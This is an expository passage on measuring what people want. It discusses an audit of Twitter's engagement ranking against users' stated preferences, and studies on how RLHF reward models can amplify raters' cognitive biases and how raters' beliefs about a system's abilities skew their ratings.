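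The audit by Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

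The table gives the average difference between the two sets of posts, in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's selection scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| reader wants such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
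| reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks the posts they see. For political posts, then, use of the site and stated preferences conflict. Across all topics, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement is still some evidence of what they want. Milli and colleagues found modest average differences, measured at one point in time, among participants who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

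Comparing the posts the algorithm selects with recent posts from accounts the user follows helps separate the algorithm's effect from the user's decisions about whom to follow. But people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them, so both sets of posts partly reflect its earlier recommendations. A comparison with a timeline the algorithm had never influenced might show a larger effect.

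Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that they had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and political hostility than the algorithm's selection, and readers felt happier. Someone who trusts deliberation over impulse might conclude that the platform should rank posts this way.

But ranking by stated preferences could leave people hearing even less from those they disagree with. Hostility fell mainly because the new timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side.

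One explanation is that people's considered preferences are themselves partisan. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Agan and colleagues' study of Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. On reflection, people may reject an impulse to favour their own race but endorse favouring their own party. If so, ranking by stated preferences instead of engagement would correct the racial bias but leave the partisan one in place.

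The pool of posts may also explain part of the result. About half of it came from the engagement-based algorithm, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. In a variant of the third timeline, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more posts from their own side. The variant depends on a judgement that hostility is bad, which didn't come from the readers' stated preferences.

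A stated preference also need not be a considered one. Participants answered as soon as they had read each post, so those whom a post angered may have answered in anger. Participants may also have given the answers they thought they ought to give. And judging twenty posts in a row may have drawn their attention to reasons that matter little to them when they read for pleasure. Analysing their reasons seems to have had this effect on the students who chose posters.

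Survey answers are also scarce, since most people rarely fill in a questionnaire about a video. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few answers a platform receives to check when engagement is a good guide. If users report more satisfaction after longer sessions, engineers can rely on session length for that kind of content. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish, and engineers could help users stop sooner. Engineers would then need surveys only to test the assumption about the planner, and could otherwise use the plentiful records of behaviour.

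### How a reward model absorbs a bias

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers first train a reward model, a program that scores each answer, to predict which answer raters prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually uses the exponential rule for noisy choice, with scores in place of utilities and a fixed rationality parameter (one divided by the noise).

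Training on people's ratings can amplify their biases, as a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates. They describe Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, though it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three out of four raters prefer the wrong answer. With a rationality of one, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. A language model trained only to maximise that score would then give the wrong answer every time, even though a quarter of the raters preferred the right one.

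To decide which judgements should get a lower rationality, Horter and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. It estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality of the rater's judgement is then

1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which rationality drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a rationality of about 0.02 and a choice with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. If the judge gives these values to the wrong and right answers about Linda, the estimate that best fits the same four ratings makes the right answer better by about 3.6 units.

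The judge assesses the rater's answer as well as the question, so a statistician who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps her full weight. A method that discounted every judgement on tricky questions would discount her correct answer along with the mistakes.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on a large set of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer in a fixed share of cases, then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on these preferences. Before this training, the model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

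| Biased to unbiased ratings | Unbiased answers, fixed rationality | Unbiased answers, varying rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column shows the amplification. In the second row, a quarter of the ratings were right, but the model almost never was. Varying the rationality prevented the collapse, and the method also worked on a second language model. Its scores on a separate test of truthfulness didn't change significantly.

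The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that it recognised more than 85% of the time, varying the rationality raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also needed some examples with known answers. They used 20 for each kind of bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

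Such examples are easy to find for the Linda puzzle, because probability theory supplies the answer, but much harder to find when a rater prefers a flattering reply to a blunt one. She may be giving in to flattery, or she may think that kindness makes the reply better. Treating her preference as a bias means deciding what she should value, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. Their simulated raters had only the biases that the questions were designed to provoke, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would detect the biases of real raters in ordinary conversations.

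### What raters think a model can do

Raters may also give misleading comparisons because they misjudge the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose two raters both value a successful trip at 10 units by the cliff road and 4 by the safe road, and going over the cliff at −100. The first thinks the car would get past the cliff 99% of the time, so she values the cliff road at 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 and prefers it. The second puts the chance at 90%, so he values the cliff road at 9 − 10 = −1 and prefers the safe road.

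A developer who assumes that both raters expect perfect driving will conclude that the second cares less about speed. If the developer trains the car on the first rater's preferences and the car turns out to drive poorly, it may learn to take a road that neither rater would have chosen for it. According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should ideally judge each action by how well the car could drive after training on their ratings.

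They also prove that if a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained system's total expected reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 10. The proof assumes a simple system that stores a separate decision for every situation and a rater who makes no random errors. The limit doesn't apply to language models, because one mistaken comparison can change their answers to many other questions.

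In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. The agent did best with a rater whose belief was accurate at three of the four rates of random movement. When it moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 with an accurate rater and −8.5 with one who expected perfect control. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with the rater who expected perfect control, averaging 3.1 against 1.5.

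To find out whether beliefs affect real raters, researchers showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, either quickly or more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

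The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because others failed attention checks, and it included only answers given with extreme confidence. The clips showed driving, so the size of any similar effect on chatbot raters is unknown. Such an effect could arise when a rater chooses between an answer that calculates a drug dose and one that refers the user to a pharmacist, because the better behavior for the model to learn depends on how often it calculates doses correctly.

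Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them samples of its current behaviour. The samples have to be representative, since a developer who showed only the successes could steer raters towards riskier choices. Even representative samples show only what the system can do now, while the ideal rating depends on what it will be able to do after training. Raters who see an early version may therefore give ratings that are too cautious for the finished one.
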